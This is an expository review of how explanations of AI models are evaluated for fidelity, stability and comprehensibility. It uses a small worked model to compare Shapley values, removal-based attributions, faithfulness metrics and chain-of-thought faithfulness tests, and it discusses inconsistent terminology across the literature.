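# Fidelity, stability and comprehensibility of AI explanations: how each is measured, and whether the measures can be told apart

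## What is scored when an explanation is evaluated?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to show people how and why a model reaches its outputs. A model is a function that a computer has learned from data. It takes an input, such as a loan application, and returns an output, such as a probability of default. Many models contain millions of learned numbers, and a person can understand very little from reading them. Researchers therefore write a second procedure, called an explainer, which probes the model and produces explanations of its outputs.

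One very common kind of explanation is the feature attribution, which gives each input feature (a column in a table, a patch of an image, a word) a number for its contribution to one output. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, distinguishes four other kinds: explanations by concepts, by examples, by a simpler stand-in model, and in ordinary language. Unlike this report, it calls the procedure the "explanation" and its output the "explanans".

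People commonly judge explanations on three qualities. Fidelity, which many authors call "faithfulness", is how accurately an explanation represents what the model does. Stability is how little an explanation changes when a stated condition changes, such as the input, the random seed or the trained model. Comprehensibility is how well a given audience understands an explanation. Whether scores for these qualities provide three separate pieces of information depends on how each score is computed.

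### A model small enough to check by hand

Let the model be f(x1, x2, x3) = 2·x1 + x2·x3, and take the input (1, 1, 1), so that the output is 3. Nobody can say what a feature contributed without saying what its absence would amount to. Here, removing a feature means setting it to 0, and with all three features removed the output is 0. Three explainers give three candidate explanations of the output:

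| Explainer | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| One-at-a-time removal | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

One-at-a-time removal, the simpler of the two serious methods, deletes each feature from the full input, scores it by how far the output falls, and restores it before deleting the next. Without x1 the output drops from 3 to 1, so x1 scores 2. Removing either x2 or x3 reduces the product x2·x3 to zero and the output from 3 to 2, so each scores 1. The scores add up to 4, more than the output of 3, because the method counts the product's contribution of 1 twice.

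Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players who produced it. The method adds features to the empty input one by one and credits each with the rise in output when it enters. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all six possible orders. x1 always adds 2, so its value is 2. x2 adds 1 if x3 is already there and nothing otherwise, and x3 precedes x2 in three of the six orders, so x2's value is 0.5. The Shapley values of all the features always sum to the model's output minus its output for the empty input.

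Both results are correct. The first gives the drop in output when one feature alone is removed, and the second gives each feature's share of the output. The third explainer is deliberately bad and returns (1, 1, 1) for every input without using the model. Its values sum to 3, which happens to match the output here, so checking the total at this one input would not expose it. At (2, 1, 1) the check would fail, because the output is 5 and the values still sum to 3.

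### Constructs and operationalisations

Fidelity is a construct, a quality that researchers cannot observe directly and have to infer from measurements. The procedure or formula that turns a construct into a score is its operationalisation. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), a critique of AI testing, borrows a finer division from social science. The background concept is the range of meanings that different people attach to a word, and the systematised concept is one explicit version of it, which somebody has to fix before anything can be measured.

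Constructs of this sort are common in work on explanations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers measure faithfulness through proxies because they can't directly observe a model's decision process. These proxies rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary across tasks and models. The running example suggests that the problem can remain even when the process is fully visible. The whole model is one line of arithmetic, yet two attributions are defensible because "contribution" was only a background concept until somebody chose a procedure for calculating it.

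*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI systems, cites the measurement researchers Jacobs and Wallach for the warning that a reliable measure can still fail to capture the construct it is meant to measure. For example, if someone measured how little the constant explainer's output varies and called the result "fidelity", the score would be the same on every repetition but would have nothing to do with the model.

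### What each score is a score of

Fidelity relates an explanation to a model, so scoring it requires the model. Stability relates explanations to each other. The attribution (2, 0.5, 0.5) cannot be scored for stability without at least one other explanation, from a similar input, another run or a retrained model. Comprehensibility relates an explanation to a person, so its score can vary from person to person. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) makes part of this distinction by separating "machine-side" metrics, which concern only the explainer and the model, from "human-side" metrics, which involve people.

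To test whether two qualities are correlated, researchers need a score for both qualities on each item. The kind of item they use is the unit of analysis. If a team has fidelity scores for 200 explanations and quiz results from 50 people, it can't correlate them until it chooses a common unit. It could average both measures by explainer, but three explainers would give only three data points. It could instead pair each explanation's fidelity score with the mean quiz result of the people who saw it. Other studies use models or people as the unit.

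The correlation between stability and fidelity can depend on whether the unit scored is an explainer or a single explanation. A constant explainer, which gives the same explanation for every input, has perfect stability and poor fidelity. In a comparison across explainers, it is one data point that lowers the correlation. Among its own explanations alone, stability does not vary, so the correlation is undefined.

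Published lists of qualities do not always separate the units being scored. Islam, Eberle and Ghafoor (2019), in *Towards Quantification of Explainability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, separate properties of explanation methods (how many models a method covers, how long it takes to run) from properties of individual explanations. They list stability under individual explanations, but define it as the similarity of explanations for similar instances. One can give a single explanation a stability score by comparing it with those for similar instances, but the score then describes the group of explanations.

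### Labels that already overlap

*The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek, 2020), a survey of terminology and evaluation, divides explainability into interpretability and fidelity. It defines interpretability as how far a human can understand an explanation, and treats comprehensibility as the same notion. Yet the first of its two conditions for interpretability, "clarity", requires a single rationale that is similar for similar instances, which is stability. Including this condition is reasonable, since explanations that differ greatly between two nearly identical patients would probably confuse a clinician. But this is a hypothesis about what helps people understand, and once it is part of the definition, no study that uses the definition can find it false. The constant explainer does very well under this definition,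 since its rationale never varies and is only three numbers long.

Saifullah, Mercier and colleagues (2024) classify scores differently in *The privacy-explainability trade-off*, which tests how privacy-protecting training affects nine explainers on eleven datasets. They quantify fidelity with four scores, one of which is Sensitivity. To compute it, they add slight random noise to an input 50 times and record the largest resulting change in the attribution. A smaller change counts as higher fidelity. This calculation never compares the attribution with the model's output, and the constant explainer would earn a perfect zero. Two of the other scores do make that comparison. The fourth measures overlap with an annotated "ground truth" region, and Saifullah and colleagues describe it as a test of whether an explanation is human-aligned. That puts it closer to plausibility, meaning how convincing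 an explanation seems to people whether or not it is faithful. A general statement about "fidelity" in this study could therefore be based on scores that measure different properties.

The most consequential of the three cases ranks two popular explainers. In *Prediction of obesity levels based on physical activity and eating habits*, Görmez, Yagin and colleagues (2025) trained six kinds of classifier on survey data from 498 people. They explained each with SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one input. They define fidelity conventionally, as the match between an explanation and the model's behaviour, but they compute the compatibility between an explainer's global ranking of the features and its local results for individual cases. LIME scored higher on all six classifiers (0.644 against 0.610 on the most accurate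 one), and they conclude that LIME is superior in fidelity.

As described in the obesity study, the calculation compares each explainer with itself, which can penalise accuracy. In the running example, x1 matters most at the input (1, 1, 1), but at (0, 3, 3) the output is 9, x1 contributes nothing, and the Shapley values are (0, 4.5, 4.5). No global ranking fits both cases, so an explainer that gets both right will disagree with its own average somewhere. The constant explainer never will, because it always gives the same three-way tie. The study's figures may well be useful for judging how uniform LIME's output is, but they give no reason to think LIME describes the classifiers better.

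Some papers on newer kinds of model also treat other properties as evidence of faithfulness. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explainable language models, treats feature importance that stays stable under controlled changes of input as a sign of greater faithfulness. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), one component of a "faithfulness" score generates five questions from a written explanation and checks whether the explanation contains enough information to answer them, so a fluent, self-contained fabrication could pass.

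### Jingle and jangle

Psychologists call these two kinds of confusion jingle and jangle errors. According to *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle* (2025), a jingle error occurs when measures of different things have the same label. For example, the questionnaire items "I do unexpected things" and "I can never find anything" both go under "orderliness", though one may be about spontaneity. A jangle error occurs when the same thing has different labels, as may be the case with "grit" and "conscientiousness". *Detecting jingle and jangle fallacies by identifying consistencies and variabilities* (2024) reports that the term "jingle" is more than 120 years old, and traces both errors to a vague connection between theory and operationalisation. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026), on measurement in social science, warns of papers that all report "bias" but measure different mixtures of things. It calls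 this a jangle error, but by the definitions above it is a jingle error.

The evidence above suggests that "fidelity" is used for different properties. So is "consistency": Islam and colleagues use it for agreement between explanations of different models on the same task, while Dembinsky and colleagues use it for stable output across repeated evaluations. "Continuity" may be the oddest case. Dembinsky and colleagues use it to mean that similar inputs yield similar explanations, while Saifullah and colleagues use it for the sum of the jumps between neighbouring numbers inside one attribution map, which they take as a measure of interpretability. Adriano Lucieri and Andreas Dengel co-wrote both papers.

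Jangle is easiest to see by holding the idea fixed. The following names all refer to some version of the thought that an explanation should change little when its input changes little:

| Name | What it counts towards | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Interpretability | Markus and colleagues |
| Sensitivity | Fidelity | Saifullah and colleagues |
| Input consistency | Faithfulness | *Towards Transparent AI* |
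| Continuity | A technical quality of its own | Dembinsky and colleagues |
| Stability | A quality of its own | Islam and colleagues |

Jingle lowers correlations between scores that are supposed to measure the same quality, whereas jangle raises them when the qualities are supposed to differ. Suppose a study took its interpretability score from the clarity condition and its fidelity score from Sensitivity. The two would very likely correlate strongly because they measure the same thing, but the result would look like evidence that faithful explanations are also easier to understand.

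Jingle gets less attention than jangle. *Beyond redundancy* (2026) attributes this imbalance in psychology to convenience, since standard statistical tools, such as tests of discriminant validity (whether measures of different constructs are distinct enough), can detect redundancy fairly easily. Detecting jingle requires comparing measures that share a name, which researchers seldom do thoroughly. Of 17 social-measurement papers that *The Proxy Presumption* examined, one fully checked its measure against an independent instrument at the same unit of analysis, twelve did so partially and four did not do so at all. Those papers are not about explanations, so the figures are only suggestive here.

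### The size of the vocabulary

The best available count of evaluation metrics comes from Dembinsky and colleagues, who reviewed 1,459 papers and kept 362 that proposed a metric or a variant of one. These papers contained more than 400 metrics, which the reviewers merged into 41 groups by similarity of method. Eighteen groups target fidelity directly, and three more do so in part. The reviewers classified nine of the 41 groups as targeting more than one quality. Few of the metrics come with a threshold for a good score.

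The review covers only metrics that a computer can calculate without human participants, so comprehensibility is not among its seven headings. The closest headings are parsimony (how concise an explanation is) and plausibility. The 41 groups are based on a judgement about how the metrics work. Two metrics that work in much the same way can still rank explainers differently, and the grouping does not test for that.

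A 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer-science meeting centre in Germany, produced a broader classification that also covers users. In a talk there, Timo Speith of the University of Bayreuth gave a preliminary count of nearly 250 proposed properties across 160 publications. The seminar's report, *Explainability in Focus* by Stumpf, Teso and Daly, sorts its criteria into three groups: understanding, split into what users believe they understand and what they demonstrably understand; fidelity and stability; and trust, reliance and performance. For most criteria, the report notes whether the evidence comes from a human or the model, and whether it is subjective or objective. This prevents a good deal of confusion by separating questionnaire answers from test results.

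In the second group, Stumpf and colleagues introduce fidelity and stability together as ways to assess an explanation's correctness before any user study. Assessing correctness first is reasonable, but stability alone is not evidence of correctness, as the constant explainer shows. They also apply stability to the model's predictions, not just its explanations. If a lending model has a hard income cut-off, two nearly identical applicants on either side of it get different decisions, and a faithful explainer may have to give them different explanations. The seminar's illustration avoids this problem by using two similar records with the same output, but its formal definition of stability doesn't require the outputs to match.

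## How is fidelity defined and measured?

Most fidelity scores are calculated by changing the input and comparing the model's response with the response that the explanation implies. Perceived fidelity, which is a person's impression that an explanation reflects the model, doesn't involve this check.

A faithful explanation can look wrong to an expert. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2026), a framework from researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, describes a flawed classifier that separates sick from healthy patients by using patient information in the background of a scan. An explanation that highlights this information would be correct about the classifier, but it would score badly on plausibility because it would not match a tumour outline. The framework requires explainers to pass a plausibility check before their fidelity is tested, so it could screen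 out the explainer that exposed the flaw.

### Agreement with a surrogate

Some explainers build a simpler model, called a surrogate, to stand in for the original. According to *Explaining and visualizing black-box models through counterfactual paths* (2023), researchers mainly use "fidelity" for the agreement between the two. For an original model f, a surrogate g and test inputs z, one common version is the mean squared difference:

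disagreement = mean over z of (f(z) − g(z))²

For a classifier, fidelity is usually the share of test inputs on which f and g choose the same class. Either way, the result depends on which inputs are tested. A surrogate fitted around one loan applicant may agree with the model only for similar applicants.

An attribution can also serve as a surrogate if we add up the values of the features that are present. The running example, 2·x1 + x2·x3, has eight inputs in which each feature is either 0 or 1. Over these eight, the mean squared difference between the sum and the model's output is 0.125 for the Shapley values (2, 0.5, 0.5), 0.5 for the constant (1, 1, 1) and 0.75 for one-at-a-time removal (2, 1, 1). The constant therefore scores better on this measure than one-at-a-time removal, even though it ignores the model.

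This is unfair to one-at-a-time removal, because its values measure drops from the full input and are not meant to be added up from zero. If the surrogate starts at the true output of 3 and subtracts the value of each missing feature, the score for one-at-a-time removal improves to 0.25. The other two scores stay the same because those attributions already sum to 3. The score can therefore depend on how the values are interpreted, even when the attribution and the model stay the same.

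### Comparing attributions with changes in output

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define faithfulness as a correlation. They fix a number of features n, draw random sets S of that size, and replace the features in each set with baseline values. For each set they record two numbers, the total attribution of the replaced features and the fall in the model's output:

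faithfulness correlation = corr over sets S of size n ( sum of φi for i in S, f(x) − f(x without S) )

Here φi is the attribution of feature i. The measure also requires a choice of baseline. Bhatt and colleagues mention an input for which the output is near zero, the mean of the training data, and a baseline learned by a generative model. They also warn that a random sample of sets may give an inaccurate estimate.

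In the running example, both serious explanations correlate perfectly with the drops for single features (2, 1 and 1) and with those for pairs. So would (100, 1, 1), since correlation ignores scale. The constant explanation has no score because its values do not vary. Fixing the size of the sets matters a good deal. If we pool all seven non-empty sets, the constant explanation gets a correlation of 0.66, because removing more features tends to increase both numbers.

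Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, use squared error instead, so that the size of the attributions counts. They subtract a random perturbation I from the input and compute:

infidelity = mean over I of ( I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)) )²

The term I·φ multiplies each attribution by the change in its feature and adds up the results, which gives the change in output that the explanation implies. Lower infidelity is better, and 0 is perfect. The perturbation may set some features to a baseline, set all of them, or add noise. In the running example each removed feature goes from 1 to 0, so I·φ is just the sum of the removed features' attributions:

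| Removed | Actual drop | Shapley | One-at-a-time | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| x2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| x3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| x1, x2 | 3 | 2.5 | 3 | 2 |
| x1, x3 | 3 | 2.5 | 3 | 2 |
| x2, x3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| x1, x2, x3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Over the three single-feature removals, infidelity is 0 for one-at-a-time removal, 0.167 for Shapley and 0.333 for the constant. Over all seven removals, it is 0.286 for one-at-a-time removal, 0.143 for Shapley and 0.571 for the constant. Which explanation has the lowest infidelity therefore depends on which removals are included, even with the same formula.

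Yeh and colleagues prove results that explain much of this. If every perturbation removes a single feature, one-at-a-time removal, which they call occlusion-1, has the lowest infidelity. Under a particular weighting of feature sets, the Shapley values have the lowest infidelity. With three features, that weighting gives equal weight to the six partial removals and infinite weight to removing all three, which forces the attributions to sum to exactly 3.

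Weighting all seven removals equally favours neither method. The attribution (2.125, 0.625, 0.625) then has the lowest possible infidelity, about 0.089. It credits x1 with more than 2, although x1 adds exactly 2 to the output whatever the other features are. An attribution with lower infidelity therefore does not always describe the model better, even for a model this simple.

These results also create a risk of circularity. Manna and Sett (2024), in *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes*, object that some metrics work so much like the explainer being tested that they mainly measure how similar the two procedures are. Their example is LIME, which resembles metrics that perturb features in order of importance. Similarly, one-at-a-time removal scores best on single-feature infidelity by construction, so that result would not be evidence of its merits.

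The online catalogue of explanation metrics from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, groups infidelity with the correlation measures. The measures in this group differ in how many features they perturb, whether they scale attributions by the size of the perturbation, and whether they use correlation or squared error. One of them is sensitivity-n, the correlation for sets of n features. Despite its name, it measures fidelity, not stability.

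### Deleting or keeping a rationale

Some explanations select features without giving them numbers. In work on language, this selection is called a rationale, and it consists of the words that supposedly mattered. DeYoung and colleagues introduced two scores for rationales in 2020, and *Towards Transparent AI* describes both as widely adopted. Let s be the probability that the model gives to the class it originally predicted, and R the rationale:

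comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

A good rationale has high comprehensiveness, meaning that removing its words weakens the prediction, and low sufficiency, meaning that keeping only those words leaves the prediction nearly unchanged. The same tests can be applied to an attribution if we take its highest-scoring features as the rationale.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can disagree completely. Suppose a film review contains "awful" and "dreadful", and the model gives "negative" a probability of 1 if either word is present. The rationale "awful" then has perfect sufficiency, but its comprehensiveness is 0 because deleting it leaves "dreadful" in the review. Whether "awful" is a faithful explanation depends on whether it is meant to show that the word was enough for the prediction or that the word was necessary.

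Rationale scores also depend only on how an explanation ranks the features. If we treat the running example's output as s, both serious explanations rank x1 first and tie x2 with x3, so they always get equal scores. The constant ties all three features, but if the software breaks ties by column order, it also selects x1 first and x2 second, and it scores as well as the Shapley values.

### Inputs unlike anything in training

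A text with most of its words missing, or a photograph with scattered grey pixels, may be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the model's training data. If the output falls after a feature is removed, that feature may have mattered, or the model may be responding erratically to a strange input. Manna and Sett point out that many removal metrics include no check for this. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) makes a similar criticism of language-model tests that insert random words.

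Suppose that in the training data x2 and x3 are always equal, both 0 or both 1. The models 2·x1 + x2·x3 and 2·x1 + x2 then give the same output for every input that occurs. But at (1, 1, 1), one-at-a-time removal gives (2, 1, 1) for the first model and (2, 1, 0) for the second. The explanations differ only because removal tests inputs such as (1, 1, 0), which never occur. An engineer worried about odd inputs in future would want to know about this difference, but a loan applicant might reasonably not care, since both models treat all real applicants identically.

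One remedy is to remove features more sensibly. Yeh and colleagues argue that deleting random pixels loses little information, because the surrounding pixels give away what was there, so they remove square patches instead. A more drastic remedy is to retrain. In ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019, researchers use an explainer to rank the features of each input, replace the top-ranked ones throughout the training and test data, and train a new model on the altered data. They then compare accuracies:

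accuracy loss = accuracy of the original model − accuracy of the retrained model

ROAR (Remove and Retrain) deletes the features an explainer ranks as most important, retrains the model on the altered inputs, and measures the loss of accuracy. A large loss suggests that the explainer found informative features. Retraining makes the altered inputs familiar to the new model, but the new model is not the one being explained. Suppose the original model used both x2 and x3, which are always equal. Deleting x2 doesn't reduce accuracy after retraining, because the new model can rely on x3. ROAR also gives one score for an explainer on a whole dataset, so it can't show whether a particular explanation is faithful.

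Other tests change the model instead of the data. In the parameter randomisation check, which Lago and colleagues recommend, researchers scramble the model's learned numbers and see whether the explanation changes. The constant explainer would fail, as it should, but both serious explainers would pass. The check can therefore detect an explainer that ignores the model, but it can't show which of the others describes the model best.

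Lago and colleagues tested their framework on 150 synthetic mammograms, and one of their examples shows that these tests can give conflicting results. After they removed the region that a heatmap marked as most important, the model's prediction stayed the same but the heatmap changed a lot. They read the changed heatmap as a sign of higher fidelity. By the comprehensiveness test, the unchanged prediction counts against the heatmap, because removing the most important region should have changed the prediction. They also acknowledge that a loss of accuracy after a perturbation can have causes other than a change in the model's reasoning.

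### An incompletely specified requirement

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that conflicts like these are what we should expect. On their account, a fidelity score fixes three things: which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to assess the model's response to each, and how to combine the assessments into one number. In symbols:

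Faith(e; x, s) = A over ω drawn from ν of ℓ(ω; s)

Here e is the explanation, x is the input and s is the model's score. The comparisons ω are drawn from the distribution ν, ℓ is the rule for assessing each one, and A aggregates the results. For infidelity, ν is the distribution of perturbations, ℓ is the negative squared error, and A is the mean. Comprehensiveness uses a single comparison, in which the rationale is deleted, and ℓ is the drop in s. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight existing criteria in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. ROAR does not fit this form because it changes the model.

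They call two scores rank-non-equivalent if, for some model, input and pair of explanations, each score strictly prefers a different explanation. To prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness are all rank-non-equivalent to each other, they construct a model with four features and an output of 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They score three attributions, using the top two features as the rationale:

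| Attribution | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each score ranks a different explanation first. The running example shows that even two versions of infidelity can be rank-non-equivalent, since one-at-a-time removal scores better than Shapley when infidelity is measured over single removals, but worse when it is measured over all seven removals. One counterexample is enough to prove non-equivalence, so these proofs do not establish how often the scores disagree in practice.

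Shanklin and colleagues distinguish three possible sources of disagreement about faithfulness. People may have competing ideas of what it is, they may share an idea but complete it differently for different purposes, or they may agree on exactly what to measure but use procedures with different errors. Shanklin and colleagues think the second best describes the criteria they reconstruct. These criteria all check a claim about the model against the model's outputs, so they share a notion of accuracy but differ in which claim they check. An attribution could be read as a prediction of how the output will change, a ranking of the features, or a selection of a few that matter, and its numbers alone don't determine which reading is right. Faithfulness is therefore "incompletely specified", and the rest of the specification has to come from how the explanation will be used.

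Their case study is the adverse action notice, in which US law requires a lender to give the principal reasons for refusing someone credit. Official guidance says these reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with a version of Shapley values. The procedure takes the difference between the applicant's score and the score of an approved reference applicant, and divides it among the factors. The notice then names the factors with the largest shares.

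The choice of reference is debatable. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, and is meant to show the applicant where the application fell short. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the reference should be an approved applicant close to the cut-off. The procedure allows this, but the bank's researchers illustrate the procedure with a much stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile on every predictor.

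Explanations are harder to get right when factors interact. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit raise the applicant's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 on their own, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method assigns 2 each to credit history and credit use, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either credit history or credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the lender's data on credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

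The joint effect has the same structure as x2·x3 in the running example, and one-at-a-time removal would rank both of its factors first. But if a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, one-at-a-time removal gives neither factor any credit, because correcting only one changes nothing. Shanklin and colleagues do not choose between the methods, but they say that a lender who uses the Shapley ranking must justify using shares of responsibility to decide which factors the applicant is told about.

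### Could some of the metrics simply be bad?

Even if all of this is true, some fidelity metrics may still be bad instruments. Shanklin and colleagues answer that their reconstructions reproduce each criterion exactly, so the criteria must define different quantities and can't be noisy readings of one. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the metrics are good, because a useless score also defines a quantity exactly. For example, if the sign of comprehensiveness were reversed, the best rationales would be those whose deletion helps the prediction most. As far as I can tell, the reversed score meets all four of the formal conditions that Shanklin and colleagues set, though they would presumably reject it when asked to justify it for a particular use.

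To test the sceptic's view, we need cases in which every reasonable specification gives the same answer. Researchers can create them with planted truth, meaning a model they build or edit so that they know the correct explanation in advance. If a metric scores a wrong explanation above the correct one in such a case, the ambiguity of "faithfulness" can't explain the error.

The simplest model with a planted truth is additive. For 2·x1 + x2 + x3 at (1, 1, 1), one-at-a-time removal and Shapley both give (2, 1, 1), and infidelity is 0 whichever features we remove. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (2023) tests explainers on such models, and cautions that passing removal-based checks does not guarantee faithfulness to the model's exact behaviour. The drawback is that additive models lack the interactions that made the two serious explainers disagree.

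*A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (2024) tests the metrics themselves. It trains decision trees on image datasets, reads the explanation of each output off the tree, and gives these explanations to four fidelity metrics. A second dataset produces fewer out-of-distribution inputs. Shanklin and colleagues report the study's conclusion that such metrics are "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". This supports the sceptic, but less firmly than it may seem. A transparent model's computation is visible, but, as the running example shows, there is more than one way to turn it into one number per feature. A low score could therefore mean that the metric is bad or that it was designed for a different kind of attribution.

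Explanations in ordinary language allow a cleaner test of fidelity metrics, because a sentence can state a reason that the model clearly did not have. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) moved toward such a test by withholding most of the input from the system that wrote some of the explanations. These explanations were bad by construction, so a good metric should give them lower scores. But the explanations they were compared with, which were written from the full input, were not guaranteed to be faithful.

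### Editing a language model's reasons

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, try to secure both sides. They make two edited versions of a language model that give the same answer for different reasons. Asked whether Paris is the capital of France, one version should answer no because it has Berlin as the capital, and the other should answer no because it has London. The explanation "Berlin is the capital" is then faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second. A metric's causal diagnosticity is the share of such pairs in which it gives the faithful explanation a strictly higher score:

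D(F) = share of pairs with F(faithful) > F(unfaithful)

Zaman and Srivastava ran the test on four tasks: checking facts, completing analogies, counting objects and answering questions that take several steps. In the main experiments, they used two fairly small models, Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (9 billion), and made the edits by putting the altered facts in the prompt. They mostly used explanations constructed to match the edits, because the models' own explanations often didn't mention the edits.

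Several of the metrics damage the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, and measure how much the prediction changes. Early answering cuts the reasoning short, filler tokens replaces it with dots, and adding mistakes inserts errors. Paraphrasing rewords the reasoning, and here a changed prediction counts against faithfulness. CC-SHAP compares which input words influence the answer with which influence the explanation. On fact-checking, these metrics had the following diagnosticity:

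| Metric | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | 0.824 | 0.280 |
| Early answering | 0.752 | 0.416 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 | 0.563 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.559 | 0.598 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.493 | 0.405 |

Guessing would score 0.5. Paraphrasing was the most dependable metric and the only one to score above 0.5 for both models on all four tasks, but its margin over guessing was small and statistically significant in only five of the eight tests. No metric did significantly better than guessing on the multi-step questions. Using larger versions of Qwen, up to 72 billion parameters, did not consistently improve the scores.

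The edits worked better on fact-checking than on analogies. Zaman and Srivastava checked them by measuring whether the supposedly faithful explanation was more predictable to the edited model than the unfaithful one. It nearly always was on fact-checking, but less than half the time on analogies. The analogy scores, including CC-SHAP's 0.939 for Gemma, are therefore weak evidence about the metrics, because the edits may not have made the supposedly faithful explanation true of the model.

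Two other metrics scored close to zero, far below the level of guessing, mostly because the scoring rule counts every tie as a failure. One is simulatability, which measures whether an explanation helps a second model predict the first model's answer. Both explanations in a pair support the same answer, so they usually get equal simulatability scores. The chain-of-thought metrics also fell sharply because of ties when they were reduced to yes-or-no verdicts. For Qwen on fact-checking, the filler tokens metric fell from 0.824 to 0.008.

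The near-zero scores also inflate the correlation in one of the study's robustness checks. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the Qwen tests with MEMIT, a method that edits the model's parameters instead of its prompt, and found that the metrics' scores under the two methods correlated at 0.91 on fact-checking. Without the two near-zero metrics, the correlation recalculated from their published figures is about −0.37. The six remaining scores are too few to show a real negative relationship, but they don't support the claimed agreement either. On analogies, the correlation remains high, at about 0.89.

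Even so, the fact-checking results are good evidence for the sceptic. The edits appear to have worked, yet the filler-tokens metric picks the right reason 82 per cent of the time for one model and 28 per cent for another, so it is not a dependable test of whether a stated reason is the model's own. A defender could fairly reply that the metric measures whether the answer depends on the written reasoning, since a model might write down a true reason and reach the same answer without it. But that is little help to anyone who uses the metric to check whether the stated reason is true.

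The evidence does not refute Shanklin and colleagues, who limit their claim to attributions and rationales. Incomplete specification explains why one-at-a-time removal and Shapley can each score best under a different version of infidelity, but not why whether a metric scores the right reason higher should depend on the language model being tested.

Later work has not produced a metric that clearly passes. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) checks new chain-of-thought metrics against an external criterion by comparing two models, one of which is considered more faithful. One metric measures how much a model's predictions shift when its reasoning is removed. It clearly separated the models but in the wrong direction, because the more faithful model's predictions shifted less. The paper instead relies mainly on gradient-based metrics, which measure how sensitive the answer is to small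 changes. Comparing two models gives only weak support for that choice, since they may differ in other ways that affect the scores.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports more encouraging results from 18 models. It measures how much a model's explanation of its own decision helps to predict its behaviour. These explanations helped more than those written by other models that had behaved identically on the same question, even when the other models were stronger. If the explanations were merely sensible, it should not have mattered which model wrote them, so the difference suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack. But the study only compares explanations with each other and has no planted truth to check them against, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* still describes validating faithfulness measures as an open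 problem.

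## How is stability defined and measured?

A stability score measures how similar explanations are to each other. A low score can mean that the explainer is faulty or that there is a real difference in what it is explaining, depending on what changed between the explanations.

### What changed?

Researchers ask explanations to stay the same under at least five conditions:

| What changes | What stays the same | Why the explanation might change |
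|---|---|---|
| The explainer's random draws | Model and input | The explainer is noisy |
| The input, slightly | Model | The explainer is erratic, or the model treats the two inputs differently |
| The random seed for training | Data and type of model | Training produced a different model |
| The type of model | Data and, roughly, accuracy | The models reach their outputs in different ways |
| The wording of a prompt | Language model and the meaning of the question | The model had a different reason, or described the same reason differently |

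Only repeated runs let us attribute instability to the explainer without examining the model. LIME and SHAP usually estimate their values from random samples, so two runs on the same model and input can give different explanations. The model is the same in both runs, so all of this variation comes from the explainer.

Stability can also be measured across retrained models. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 neural networks on five datasets. In each pool they varied one source of randomness: the initial weights, the order of the training data, or dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. They then compared the attributions of networks that had similar accuracy and predicted the same class for an input. On tabular data, the networks' most important features generally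 overlapped least when the initial weights varied. On images, the three sources of randomness differed less in their effects.

The four explainers in that study have no random component in their standard forms, so the disagreement comes from the networks. This disagreement is not necessarily an error. Two training runs could produce the two models from the last section, 2·x1 + x2·x3 and 2·x1 + x2, which agree on every real input, and one-at-a-time removal would correctly give them different explanations.

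Changing the type of model raises the same issue. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) examines why attributions differ between models of different types whose predictions agree. It proposes a score for how consistently explanations across such models reflect a signal in the data. The score could help a doctor who wants to know which factors predict a disease, but a bank that has to explain a refusal needs to know about the one model it used.

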